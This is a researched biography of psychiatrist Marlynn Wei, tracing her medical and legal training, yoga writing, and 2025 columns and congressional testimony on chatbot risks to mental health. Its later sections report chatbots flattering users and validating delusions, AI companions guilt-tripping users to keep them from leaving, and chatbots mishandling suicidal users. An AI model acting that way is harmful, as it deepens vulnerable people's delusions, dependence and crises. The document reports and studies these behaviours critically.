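# Marlynn Wei: a career in psychiatry, law and writing about AI

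## Training in medicine and law, psychotherapy practice and early writing

Marlynn Wei is a psychiatrist, psychotherapist and author in New York City who also holds a law degree. Wei writes the Urban Survival column for *Psychology Today* and is mentioned in debates about chatbots mainly because of columns published there in 2025 on how chatbots can affect users' mental health. Wei was also a witness before Congress that November. *Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations Hearing on November 18, 2025* (2025), from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, lists Wei among those due to speak on the risks and benefits of chatbots. Most of Wei's earlier career had nothing to do with AI.

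In *Testimony of Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D.*, Wei (2025) distinguished three kinds of chatbot because their benefits and risks differ. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle many tasks, and people also use them for emotional support. Companies design and market AI companions as friends, romantic partners or characters. Developers build therapy chatbots to deliver mental health support or psychotherapy, but few of these chatbots have gone through clinical testing. "AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for cases in which a person loses touch with reality while using a chatbot heavily. Wei considered it uncertain whether chatbots cause such episodes or only contribute to them in people already at risk.

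### Yale and Massachusetts General

Wei earned a first degree at Yale College. *Dr. Marlynn Wei, MD*, a profile on the medical booking site Zocdoc, lists a college prize in the humanities. *Mar Hwa Wei*, a Media Art Exploration biography under the name Wei uses as an artist, mentions studies in philosophy, ethics and aesthetics. Wei then went to medical school at Yale, and Doximity, a professional network for physicians, lists Wei in the class of 2007.

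Wei also earned a JD (Juris Doctor), the standard professional law degree in the United States, at Yale Law School. The degree usually takes three years after a first degree, and graduates must be admitted to a state's bar before they can practise law. Wei's medical and legal studies seem to have overlapped. In January 2007, the year Wei received the medical degree, the blog post *Analysis and Critique of Apology Laws* described Wei as being "of the Yale Law School" (Michel-Adrien, 2007). While at the law school, Wei worked as a senior editor on two journals, the *Yale Journal of Health Policy, Law, and Ethics* and the *Yale Law Journal*.

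After medical school, Wei trained in psychiatry in the residency programme run jointly by Massachusetts General Hospital and McLean Hospital, both teaching hospitals of Harvard Medical School. A residency in the United States is several years of paid, supervised work with patients in one specialty. Wei became a chief resident at Massachusetts General, a senior trainee who helps to run the programme and teach the others, and received the hospital's Anne Alonso Award for excellence in psychotherapy. Wei also earned certification from the American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology.

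Doximity lists another Harvard-affiliated hospital, Brigham and Women's, for the residency. This is probably a mistake, because UX Magazine's *Marlynn Wei*, Linda Konner Literary Agency's *Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D.* and Zocdoc all name the Massachusetts General and McLean programme, and the chief residency and the award both belong to Massachusetts General. The three biographies may well all be based on Wei's own account, which would make them weaker evidence than three independent sources, though Wei is the person least likely to get the hospital wrong.

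### A law degree and a paper on apologies

There is little evidence that Wei has done legal work. Wei has a law degree and has published articles in law journals, and the Linda Konner Literary Agency lists Wei as a member of the Massachusetts Bar Association. That association is a voluntary professional body, so membership is not a licence to practise. None of the public biographies mentions a law firm, a legal client or a court case. Wei is most safely described as a psychiatrist with legal training who has written about law.

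Wei's best documented legal article is "Doctors, Apologies, and the Law: An Analysis and Critique of Apology Laws", published in *The Journal of Health Law* in 2007. Foster (2006), in *Article on apology provisions*, had already recommended a version to a mailing list of legal academics in August 2006, so Wei must have written it before finishing medical school.

Apology laws keep certain statements by a defendant out of evidence in a liability suit. They are meant to let physicians who have harmed a patient speak more freely, without fear that an apology will be used against them in court. Wei doubted that the laws would address the cause of physicians' silence. Physicians hide mistakes from other physicians as well as from patients and families, and the threat of a suit is a less obvious reason to hide them from colleagues. Wei traced the silence to professional norms, the unwritten expectations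 doctors absorb about error and competence, and argued that the laws would not influence these norms. The article also considered other changes in law and policy that might encourage disclosure.

Later evidence supports part of this. *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* (2021), a review in a journal of psychiatry and law, counts 39 states with such laws, along with the District of Columbia, and finds that they have not yet brought malpractice rates down. It also cites a survey from 2007, the year of Wei's article, in which 95% of 338 physicians felt obliged to tell patients about a harmful error. Only 41% had ever disclosed a minor one, and 5% a major one. (These are shares of physicians, some of whom may never have made a major error, so the gap between belief and conduct is smaller than it looks.)

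Studies of the laws' effects disagree. The economists Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu concluded that the laws had increased apologies and cut the average malpractice payment by 12.8%, but their database held only claims that ended in payment. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues, whose insurance data also covered unpaid claims, found no change in a physician's overall chance of facing a claim, but claims against non-surgeons became more likely to end in a lawsuit. They reason that a patient who hears "I'm sorry" without hearing what went wrong may start to suspect a mistake.

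Unlike Wei, the review *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* attributes the laws' poor results to their partial protection. Most states protect only an expression of regret and allow an admission of fault to be used in court. If the review is right, better drafting could fix a problem that Wei thought the law could not affect. Comparing the states that protect full admissions with the rest would help settle the question, but McMichael and colleagues left out the full-admission states because there are so few.

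Results from hospitals that went further than the statutes give some support to Wei's emphasis. In their disclosure programmes, such hospitals look for errors, tell patients about them and offer compensation, often after training staff for the conversation. At the University of Michigan Health System, monthly malpractice claims fell from about 7.0 per 100,000 patients in 2001 to about 4.5 in 2007. This before-and-after comparison covers only one hospital system, and other things may have changed in those years, but it suggests that an employer can change habits that a rule of evidence does not affect.

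UX Magazine also names the *Harvard Human Rights Journal* among the places where Wei has published.

### Papers from hospital psychiatry

Wei's medical papers are practical pieces written with colleagues. In *An approach to the patient in crisis*, published in *The Medical Clinics of North America*, Brendel, Wei and Edersheim (2010) discussed how a physician should judge whether a patient is likely to commit suicide or harm someone else. They described what such an assessment contains, asked which of the contributing factors a clinician can modify, and proposed a framework for managing the risk. A clinician can't change a past suicide attempt, which raises the risk, but can treat depression or arrange for someone to remove a gun from the house. The assessment is slow and depends on follow-up questions, and Wei later faulted chatbots for asking too few of them.

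A year later, Wei, Querques and Stern (2011) published *Teaching Trainees about the Practice of Consultation-Liaison Psychiatry in the General Hospital*, which starts from the view that young psychiatrists need to learn the scope of psychiatric practice in a general hospital. Consultation-liaison psychiatry is the care of people whose mental and physical illnesses overlap, such as a surgical patient who becomes confused or someone who has just learned they have advanced cancer. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Consultation Liaison Psychiatry*, consultation-liaison psychiatrists also work in primary care and outpatient clinics, such as diabetes clinics, and a psychiatrist can specialise in the field through a further one-year fellowship. Wei received the William Webb fellowship from the Academy of Psychosomatic Medicine, the field's professional body, according to Zocdoc.

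Wei was the second of six authors on a 2014 paper about the legal risk in programmes that give mental health advice about children by telephone. Because the person giving the advice may never examine the patient, it can be hard to say who is responsible if the advice turns out badly.

### The private practice

Wei later set up a psychotherapy practice in Manhattan. In the congressional testimony, Wei described it as offering "psychodynamic and integrative therapy to adults and professionals". Psychodynamic therapy rests on the idea that feelings and expectations outside a person's awareness, many of them formed in early relationships, shape present troubles. Patient and therapist look for these patterns together, including those that arise between them. Wei said such treatments take 6 to 12 months or more, and thought them harder for a chatbot to deliver than structured methods such as cognitive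 behavioural therapy, which teaches a patient to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

Integrative therapy draws on several schools of therapy. Wei's methods, as listed on Zocdoc, include psychodynamic and cognitive behavioural work, mindfulness, and Internal Family Systems, which treats the mind as a set of parts with different aims. Wei also often recommends supplements and tries to keep medication to a minimum. AbeBooks' *Marlynn Wei* lists nutrition, exercise and yoga as further parts of the approach. As a physician, Wei can prescribe drugs, but the practice does not offer appointments for medication alone.

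Clients usually come weekly. Wei describes them as high-achieving people in fields such as finance, technology, law and the arts. The practice takes no insurance, although clients can ask their insurers for partial repayment. Its listed focus areas are anxiety, stress, relationships and work, but not psychosis. Like every psychiatrist, Wei saw psychotic patients during residency, but nothing public suggests that Wei routinely treats them in this practice. Wei's later testimony about delusions and chatbots drew on research papers and cases reported in the press, not on Wei's own patients.

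### Yoga, burnout and the wellness column

Wei took up yoga during the residency. Hachette Book Group's *Marlynn Wei, MD* dates the start to 2008 and mentions a later 200-hour teaching certificate. By March 2016 Wei was a contributing editor at Harvard Health, the medical school's publishing arm for the general public. Wei's blog post there, *New survey reveals the rapid rise of yoga* (2016), reported that the number of Americans doing yoga had grown by more than half in four years. Three in four Americans thought yoga was good for you, and Wei wrote that medical science supported this view.

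In June 2017, Wei and James E. Groves, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General, published *The Harvard Medical School Guide to Yoga* to reach people who were curious about yoga but put off by difficult poses. Their eight-week programme combines postures with breathing exercises, meditation and self-reflection. They also cover safety, offer sequences that readers can adapt, and explain the "eight limbs" of yoga, a classical discipline that runs from ethical conduct to deep meditation and includes physical postures as only one part.

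The publisher of *The Harvard Medical School Guide to Yoga* says that Wei and Groves rely on modern medical science, unlike guides based on one yogi's expertise, and points to a growing number of studies on stress, fitness and chronic illness. It also says the two have had "tremendous success" with the techniques, but this is a clinician's impression, not evidence from a trial of the book's eight-week programme. Cholette, who reviewed the book for the journal *Metapsychology*, found it comprehensive and accessible, and noted that it was candid about yoga's risks, though these are minor.

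Wei's other writing for Harvard Health was similar. Harvard Health Publishing's *Self-care for the caregiver*, which its editors adapted from an article by Wei, is about exhaustion among caregivers. It recommends ten minutes of slow breathing a day (in for a count of five, hold for five, out for five), decent food and sleep. It also recommends keeping up with friends and looking for a local support group, because knowing that others are in the same position makes it easier to be kind to oneself.

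Wei also wrote for HuffPost and *Psychology Today*. Wei was contributing to *Psychology Today* by early 2017, since a Linda Konner Literary Agency biography that still gave the yoga book's publication date as spring 2017 already called Wei a featured contributor. By about 2020, Wei's contributions there had received more than 2.5 million views, according to Media Art Exploration.

The agency's biography, written to promote Wei as a speaker, gives a fair idea of what Wei was known for at the time. It lists eight suggested talks, none of them about AI. The topics include burnout, everyday mindfulness, mindfulness for leaders, self-compassion and the best foods for improving mood. The 2019 press mentions listed on Doximity are still about yoga, mindfulness, and exercise as an aid to memory. Wei's interactive play about an AI company, *Elixir: Digital Immortality*, was in development the following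 year.

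## The turn to artificial intelligence, 2020 to April 2025

### A play about digital immortality

Wei's earliest known work on AI is the play *Elixir*, which Wei developed in 2020 under the name Mar Hwa Wei, as a Playspace artist with Pipeline Theatre. Its audience deals with a fictional start-up, also called Elixir, that offers digital immortality. The phrase usually means preserving a version of a person as software, built from their messages and recordings, that others can talk to after the person dies.

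Media Art Exploration (MAX), an arts organisation, presented a version of *ELIXIR* online in June 2020. MAX describes it as a one-on-one performance about social media and digital connections during the COVID-19 pandemic. The actor Maggie McCaffery introduced a session. Christine Jones, whose other credits include *Harry Potter and the Cursed Child*, provided the scenic elements, Zoe Hurwitz designed the piece, and Ryan Ferreira supplied the music. MAX later announced a further instalment, *ELIXIR: The Funnel*, for a coming February, but it is unclear whether it took place.

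MAX's artist biography of Wei lists the themes of the work as mortality, loss and memorialisation, and digital and authentic identity. It mentions performances at interactive arts festivals and New York galleries, but does not name the venues or make clear whether *Elixir* was performed there. Wei's television script *Radiant* was a finalist for a best TV series award. MAX does not describe *Elixir* as a play about mental illness, but its subject came up again in Wei's clinical work. In the 2025 testimony to Congress, Wei included chatbots that imitate real people, living or dead, among the AI characters that users can become attached to.

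Wei's main biographies don't explain why a psychiatrist known for yoga and advice on burnout began to write about AI. UX Magazine lists human-AI collaboration, AI in mental health and neurotechnology among Wei's research interests, but gives no reason for them. The articles start the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which makes the release an obvious possible reason, but *Elixir* is more than two years older than ChatGPT. Wei also has a newsletter, *AI & Mental Health*, which its entry in the Reletter directory dates to about 2023. Reletter calls it weekly, but 49 issues in roughly three years is closer to one every three weeks.

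### Articles on AI and empathy

UX Magazine, which covers the design of digital products, published one article by Wei on AI in 2023 and two in 2024. In *Can Human-AI Collaboration Enhance Empathy?* (2023), Wei argued that AI should assist people, not replace them, in work that depends on human judgement, such as mental health care. The example was HAILEY, a system that Sharma and colleagues had tested with users of TalkLife, a forum where people support one another. The user drafts a reply, HAILEY suggests wording that would express more empathy, and the user accepts the suggestion, rewords it or ignores it.

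About 63% of the people who tried HAILEY found its feedback helpful, and 77% wanted something like it on the forum. Those who consulted it accepted 64% of its suggestions, reworded 18% and rejected 17%. About 70% felt more confident about giving support afterwards. Wei described the benefit of working with the AI as a gain in how able people felt, and put it at nearly 20% overall and 39% among people who find empathy hard to express. But 37 of the 139 people with access to HAILEY never used it, some because its advice was too general or rested on wrong assumptions about the situation.

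Wei noted that the people who received the messages did not rate them, so nobody knows whether they felt better supported. That is a large gap, because a writer can feel more empathetic while the reader notices no difference or finds the message slightly canned. Wei also wanted longer studies to see whether users' empathy would improve, and tests on live chat, where people have less time to think than on a forum.

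Sharma and colleagues had excluded crises from their test. Wei proposed that such a system should learn when empathy is the wrong response and instead offer practical help, point to a crisis hotline or pass the problem to a human moderator. This is close to what is now called a crisis protocol, a set procedure for a chatbot to recognise a user in danger and direct them to human help. Wei raised it as a design consideration near the end of a 2023 article, whose last line called a trustworthy empathy tool a potential "game-changer".

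Wei's next article, *ChatGPT Outperforms Humans in Emotional Awareness Test* (2024), was about a chatbot working alone. It described an experiment that Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations* (2023). The researchers gave ChatGPT 20 short scenarios from the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale and asked what each person in them would feel. The scale has five levels, from answers that mention only a physical sensation, through those that name a single emotion, to those that describe a blend of several. ChatGPT scored above the human average, and two licensed psychologists who read its answers judged them highly accurate.

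ChatGPT scored higher when the researchers repeated the test in February 2023, a month after the first run. Its first answer about a couple reunited after weeks apart mentioned excitement, happiness and relief, and its second added tears and gratitude. The researchers attributed the improvement to updates or user feedback between the two runs. It could also be partly chance, since a chatbot's answers to the same question vary.

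The test is easy for a language model. PsyPost's *ChatGPT is much better than humans at accurately identifying emotions* pointed out that the writer of a fictional scenario has already picked out the few details that matter, which makes the task very different from recognising emotions in real life. Wei argued instead that naming a feeling correctly is not the same as responding well to it.

Wei cited a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* of medical questions on Reddit, in which raters preferred ChatGPT's answers to physicians' by a factor of 3.6 for quality and 9.8 for empathy. The physicians' answers tended to be much shorter, which may explain some of the difference. Wei then raised the problem of "artificial intimacy", a closeness based on a machine's imitation of empathy, which could leave people lonelier. Wei thought it safer "for now" to keep a human involved, both because of that risk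 and because chatbots can be biased or make things up. For example, ChatGPT could draft a reply to a patient and a physician could revise it.

This is the same recommendation as in the HAILEY article. In 2023 Wei favoured collaboration mostly because it helped people write better messages. By 2024 she also favoured it because relying on a machine for empathy might do harm.

### App design and emotional dependence

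In *6 Ways to Improve Psychological AI Apps and Chatbots* (2024), Wei addressed the problem that most people who install a mental health app soon stop using it. In one study, only 5 to 19% of users were still active after a week. Wei's advice drew on another study, in which researchers interviewed users of an app and a chatbot for cutting down on drinking. People gave up because of technical problems, faulty notifications, repetitive material and a long setup. One person lost their data after the app made them register again, and another was told they had met a daily goal that they had missed. Interviews like these can identify reasons for quitting but can't show how common each reason is.

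Wei recommended easy setup, tracking, personal feedback, less repetition, adjustable reminders, and access to the app's features without going through the bot. She based the case for tracking on therapy, where someone who records each drink starts to notice the habit, which mindfulness teachers call developing an "observer mind". She also compared the chatbot to a therapist, saying that people come back if they have a good working relationship with it and that novelty and a positive tone help.

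Here Wei treated sustained use as a key to success, which is reasonable for an app that helps people drink less, since it only helps if they keep using it. But the same features could keep a lonely person talking to a chatbot for hours. In the 2025 testimony, Wei described how falling use pushes companies to make their chatbots "sticky", and warned against designing purely for engagement. The 2024 article contains no such warning, though it does advise letting users avoid the bot, which gives them some control.

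Wei wrote about the danger of overuse in *Psychology Today* that autumn. QOSHE, a site that indexes newspaper and magazine columns, lists "Spending Too Much Time With AI Could Worsen Social Skills" under 7 October 2024, with a summary that mentions the possible downsides of emotional dependence on AI. Emotional dependence here means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it harms the user's life or relationships. Artificial intimacy raises this concern because a chatbot that is always available and rarely disagrees gives its user little practice at dealing with people who are less available and disagree more often.

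"Do We Trust AI to Help Make Decisions for Mental Health?" followed on 4 November. According to its summary line, new research suggested that learning about AI makes people trust it "a little more". Whether more trust benefits patients depends on how reliable the AI is.

AI was still only one of Wei's subjects. QOSHE lists a column on assertiveness in September and one on imposter syndrome in December. Wei's worries about AI were also fairly mild compared with what came later. The three UX Magazine articles deal with loneliness, errors, bias and bad design, but not delusions, the subject of Wei's "AI psychosis" column in July 2025.

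### The Therabot trial

The last of these early columns, "AI therapist shows promise in treating depression and anxiety", was hopeful. Live Forever Club, a website that lists Wei's articles, dates it to 1 April 2025, with a summary that credits the chatbot's use of cognitive behavioural therapy. Five days earlier, researchers at Dartmouth College had published the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot, in the journal *NEJM AI*. Older therapy chatbots mostly followed a script. A generative chatbot composes each reply, so it can respond to what a user writes, but its developers can't check every reply in advance.

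The Dartmouth team had learned about that risk early. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a New York Times report, their first chatbot gave despairing replies and made suicidal statements of its own. A second version repeated psychotherapy clichés and kept blaming users' problems on their parents. MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) reported that Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues had been training their bot in clinical best practice for more than five years, through much trial and error. Experts developed the training data for the version in the trial, and the team monitored its replies for unsafe or inappropriate content.

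The trial had 210 participants, according to MedPath's trade summary, *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. About half of them used Therabot and the rest went without treatment. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives a total of 106, which appears to be the Therabot group alone. Participants came from across the United States and had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or an eating problem. Dartmouth says this last group had a diagnosed eating disorder, while MPR News and MedPath say they were at risk of one. The Therabot group used the chatbot on their phones and exchanged about ten messages a day with it.

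| Symptoms | Average reduction at eight weeks in people with access to Therabot |
|---|---|
| Depression | 51% |
| Anxiety | 31% |
| Disordered eating | 19% |

In the testimony, Wei gave these figures as reductions "compared to a wait-list group", but they are more likely falls from the participants' own starting scores, which is how MedPath presents the figure for depression. This matters because people often seek help when they feel worst, and many improve somewhat without treatment. If depression scores in the untreated group had fallen by 20%, for example, a good part of the 51% reduction would have happened without Therabot. The chatbot group improved more than the untreated group, as Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reported, but we can't tell by how much from the percentages alone.

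The control group was on a waitlist and received no treatment until the trial ended. This is a weak comparison. People on a waitlist know they are getting nothing, and some may put off looking for help elsewhere while they wait. The Therabot group had daily conversation, a sense that something was being done and a reason to expect improvement. Any of these can lift a person's mood, so the trial can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from the effect of having something friendly to write to. A fairer test would give the comparison group a general-purpose chatbot or a scripted self-help app for the same eight weeks.

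Jacobson told MPR News that the effects "strongly mirror" those in the best trials of psychotherapy. But those trials had different patients and control groups, and this one had no group treated by a human therapist. Participants did report that they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth. This is encouraging because the relationship with a therapist matters a lot to treatment, but Wei had called this kind of bond artificial intimacy the year before.

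The result is also weak evidence about the chatbots that most people can use. Therabot was not on sale, and its developers monitored it throughout. Michael Heinz and colleagues, who ran the trial, wrote that existing companion chatbots can be highly engaging but that nobody has trained or evaluated them to treat clinical-level symptoms.

In November 2025, Wei still called the Therabot research "promising" but noted the waitlist problem and the need for longer studies. Wei also cited a pooled analysis of 18 earlier chatbot trials. In those trials, depression and anxiety had improved at eight weeks, when the Therabot figures end, but the benefit was no longer significant at three months.

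## The 2025 columns on "AI psychosis" and chatbot risks

Two months after the hopeful column on Therabot, Wei published the first of five *Psychology Today* columns on the harm chatbots can do. The last came out on 20 October 2025. Wei's testimony to Congress that November cites all five columns and research on the same problems. The chatbot tests in that research used models from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released newer ones, so the percentages apply to the chatbots of that time.

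### Chatbots as therapists

"Can AI Be Your Therapist? New Research Reveals Major Risks" appeared on 31 May. Five weeks earlier, Moore and colleagues had posted a study of how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, respond to people with mental health problems. That study is probably part of the "new research" in the column's title, though Wei's testimony cites the two separately.

Moore and colleagues tested general-purpose chatbots and commercial therapy chatbots with messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions or obsessive-compulsive disorder. By Wei's account, the general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately 60 to 80% of the time, the therapy chatbots about half the time, and licensed therapists 93% of the time. One therapy chatbot expressed sympathy about a lost job and then gave information that could have helped the user attempt suicide.

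The study scored replies and did not follow patients, so it doesn't contradict the Therabot trial, in which closely monitored users improved. A chatbot can help most of its users and still fail the few in danger. Wei also cited a trial by Liana Spytska with 104 anxious women in a war zone, who had access to either a supportive chatbot or a human therapist for three hours a week. After four weeks, anxiety had fallen 30 to 35% in the chatbot group and 45 to 50% in the therapist group. Wei thought therapy chatbots could not yet safely replace clinicians, particularly in a crisis.

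### The July column and the feedback loop

On 21 July Wei published "The Emerging Problem of 'AI Psychosis'", about press reports of AI psychosis. In a HuffPost article, *'AI Psychosis' Is A Real Problem*, Wei defined the term as cases of increasing delusional thoughts "amplified by AI and possibly induced by AI". A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. Psychosis is broader and also includes hallucinations and disorganised thinking.

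Wei's testimony explains the cases by a feedback loop between user and chatbot. It is supposed to work like this:

1. The user voices a false belief, such as a suspicion that colleagues are plotting against them.
2. The chatbot agrees, or at least treats the belief as reasonable.
3. The user becomes more convinced and returns with a stronger version.
4. The chatbot bases its next reply on the whole conversation, which now includes the stronger version, and goes further too.

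Nothing outside the conversation interrupts the loop. The chatbot can't check what is happening in the user's life, and a user who spends hours with it may be seeing less of the people who would object. That weakens reality testing, the ability to tell what is real, because most people rely partly on others for it.

The second step depends on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Sycophancy comes partly from training, in which people rate a model's replies and developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views. Wei cited a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which models affirmed users 50% more than humans would, even in scenarios that most people see as manipulative or deceptive.

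The name Wei used for the loop in the testimony comes from *Technological folie à deux*, a 2025 preprint by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues. Folie à deux is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The preprint came out on 28 July, a week after Wei's column, so she probably didn't draw on it for the column. Dohnány and colleagues thought the loop could affect anyone, but expected it to be worse in people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence and are more often isolated.

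Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea by having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play both sides of a conversation. The simulated user began by asking whether coworkers had left them out of lunch on purpose. The researchers paired five kinds of user with six styles of chatbot and ran each pairing ten times, for 300 conversations. The same model, in a separate role, rated every message for paranoia on a scale from 1 to 10. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The user's messages predicted the chatbot's replies more strongly than the reverse (0.52 against 0.37 in their statistical model).

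The simulation had no human participants, and the researchers instructed the model to act out various degrees of paranoia and styles of reply. It shows that the loop can occur but provides little evidence of how often it does. Dohnány and colleagues called many aspects of their proposal speculative, but two of them had seen similar patterns in their British clinics among people with emerging psychosis or mania who used chatbots extensively.

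Wei listed three themes in the reported delusions. Some users believed they had discovered a special truth or power through the AI, some thought it was godlike, and some fell in love with it or took it for a best friend. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues had described nearly the same themes in *Delusions by Design?*, a 2025 review of reported cases. Wei's testimony cites the preprint's fifth version, from 22 August. It is unclear whether an earlier version informed the July column.

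Wei also cited Morrin and colleagues, who cautioned that causation is unproven. The column was still in use as a reference in October 2026, when *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) linked the term "AI psychosis" to it.

### Four kinds of risk

"Hidden Mental Health Dangers of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots" followed in early September. Wei dates it to 6 September, while the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose staff summarised it for a hearing, dates it to 8 September. Wei sorted the psychological risks of chatbots into four groups.

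| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Relational | A lonely user grows attached to a chatbot and withdraws from friends |
| Reality-testing | A chatbot supports a user's belief that a relative is spying on them |
| Crisis management | A chatbot misses the warning signs in a suicidal user's messages |
| Systemic | A user confides in a chatbot as if it were a therapist, without the legal protection of a therapist's confidentiality |

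The committee cites the column, along with *The Wall Street Journal*, for the case of a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself that summer. He had called ChatGPT his best friend, and his conversations with it may have fed a delusion that his mother was part of a surveillance operation against him. The committee's staff wrote that the chatbot may have worsened a "growing paranoia".

By November Wei had reduced the four groups to three, combining delusions and false information from chatbots with missed crises under "clinical and safety risks". The September version kept delusions and missed crises separate, which is useful because a crisis often shows up in a single alarming message that a company can design a filter to catch, while a delusion may build up over weeks of messages that look harmless one at a time. Dohnány and colleagues similarly thought existing filters were good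 at catching openly suicidal content but poor at detecting a slow shift in belief.

### Companions that don't let users leave

The 21 September column, "The Dark Side of AI Companions: Emotional Manipulation", is the only one of the five that Wei's testimony pairs with a particular study. In that study, Julian De Freitas and two colleagues examined how AI companions respond when a user tries to end a conversation. Five of the six companions used manipulative tactics, which included guilt ("You're leaving me already?"), hints that the user was about to miss something, and claims to need the user.

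According to Wei, the tactics raised engagement 14-fold, but users stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. A company that measures only how long users stay would count an angry reply as a success. Wei wanted chatbots to model healthy boundaries, which would include accepting a user's goodbye.

Wei also cited an earlier paper by De Freitas and colleagues that is more favourable to companions. It found that they reduced loneliness over a week. Wei thought the benefit often declined with time and that heavy use could make loneliness worse. The evidence for the claim about heavy use is harder to interpret, since lonely people are also more likely to turn to a companion. In a four-week study of ChatGPT, voice conversations reduced loneliness at first, but the advantage shrank among people who used them most.

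### Adolescents in an emergency

"New Studies Reveal Mental Health Blindspots of AI Chatbots" came out on 20 October. Its subject matches a group of studies that Wei discusses in the testimony under "crisis blindness", the failure to recognise a user in acute distress. In one of these studies, published in *JAMA Network Open*, Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested how consumer chatbots responded to scenarios of adolescents in a mental health emergency. Wei doesn't say in the testimony whether the column covered this study.

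| Response to the scenarios | AI companions | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately | 22% | 83% |
| Escalated the situation appropriately | 40% | 90% |
| Gave an appropriate mental health referral | 11% | 73% |

The products closest to people's emotional lives did worst, as the therapy chatbots did in Moore and colleagues' study. This may be partly because companions are designed to stay in character and keep the conversation going, while a good response to an emergency means breaking off and sending the user to someone else. The general-purpose chatbots did much better but still failed in about one in six scenarios, and far more people use them.

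Wei cited other work that suggests the weakness goes beyond missing obvious emergencies. Ryan McBain and colleagues found that chatbots had difficulty with messages of intermediate suicide risk, where a clinician would need to ask more. Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues studied general-purpose chatbots as counsellors and found that they validated unhealthy beliefs, imposed solutions and gave one-size-fits-all replies. Users who knew about AI or had experience of mental health care could correct these errors. Users with neither were more exposed, and presumably had the fewest alternatives.

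### Do chatbots cause psychosis?

When Wei wrote the July column, the evidence was mostly journalism, and clinical reports came later. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, published a case of new-onset psychosis in a chatbot user. They said it was still unclear how many of the cases in the media were new illness and how many were existing problems getting worse. A single case can't settle that, because psychosis also begins in people who have never used a chatbot.

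The best clinical evidence so far comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reported that they classified 28 patients, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and was the object of the delusion in another 21%. The remaining cases, about four patients, include any in whom the chatbot set off new symptoms.

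Another result, that 61% of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, can still fit this explanation, because a first episode usually follows a period when a person feels that something odd is going on and can't explain it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers", and that a chatbot could make the psychosis worse. On this account, people are already becoming ill when they use the chatbot but don't yet have a diagnosis.

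The Vanderbilt figures come from one medical centre, and the researchers rated the chatbot's role on a scale that has not been clinically validated. The count of 28 is also likely too low, because records only include chatbot use that a clinician asked about and wrote down. The researchers noted that 24 of the cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic OpenAI model. That timing fits Wei's mechanism, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were both growing over the same period.

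*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gives a rather different picture, based on 185 accounts of harm, about half from users and the rest from relatives, partners and others who knew them. The researchers judged that 102 involved delusions. Only 5.9% of the 185 had a reported history of psychosis, and 32.4% had any previous mental illness. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that most of the users had been mentally well beforehand. However, the survey drew people who already linked the harm to a chatbot, and neither users nor their families are well placed to spot the early signs of psychosis.

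Many of the beliefs in the same accounts are close to Wei's three themes. The most common, in 46% of the delusional cases, was that the AI was conscious, and religious and mystical ideas and supposed scientific discoveries were also frequent. But 34% of the delusional cases involved persecution, which fits none of her themes, even though the September column had discussed a man who thought his mother was spying on him. The researchers found the chatbot validating the belief in 49% of the delusional cases. In the rest, this crucial second step of the loop either didn't happen or wasn't in the account.

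Figures from the companies are much larger, but they don't show that chatbots cause harm. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people out of 800 million. Dohnány and colleagues put the share of people who experience psychosis in their lifetime at about 3%. With so many users, ChatGPT would have many with psychosis even if it were harmless.

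*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a theoretical argument that the loop does not need a vulnerable user. In its model, even a perfectly rational user, who changes their beliefs by exactly the amount the evidence warrants, can spiral when the chatbot is sycophantic. As a made-up example, suppose a user thinks a theory has a 10% chance of being right, and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if it is. Each agreement then doubles the odds, from 1:9 to 2:9 and so on, reaching 32:9, or 78%, after five agreements. If the chatbot would have agreed anyway, the user has become fairly sure without learning anything about the theory.

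A model of this kind shows that something can happen, but it may not explain real cases. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) points out that nobody had yet ruled out the possibility that the user's delusion would have developed in the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. It also warns against assuming that a chatbot should simply contradict the user, because contradicting a delusion often doesn't work.

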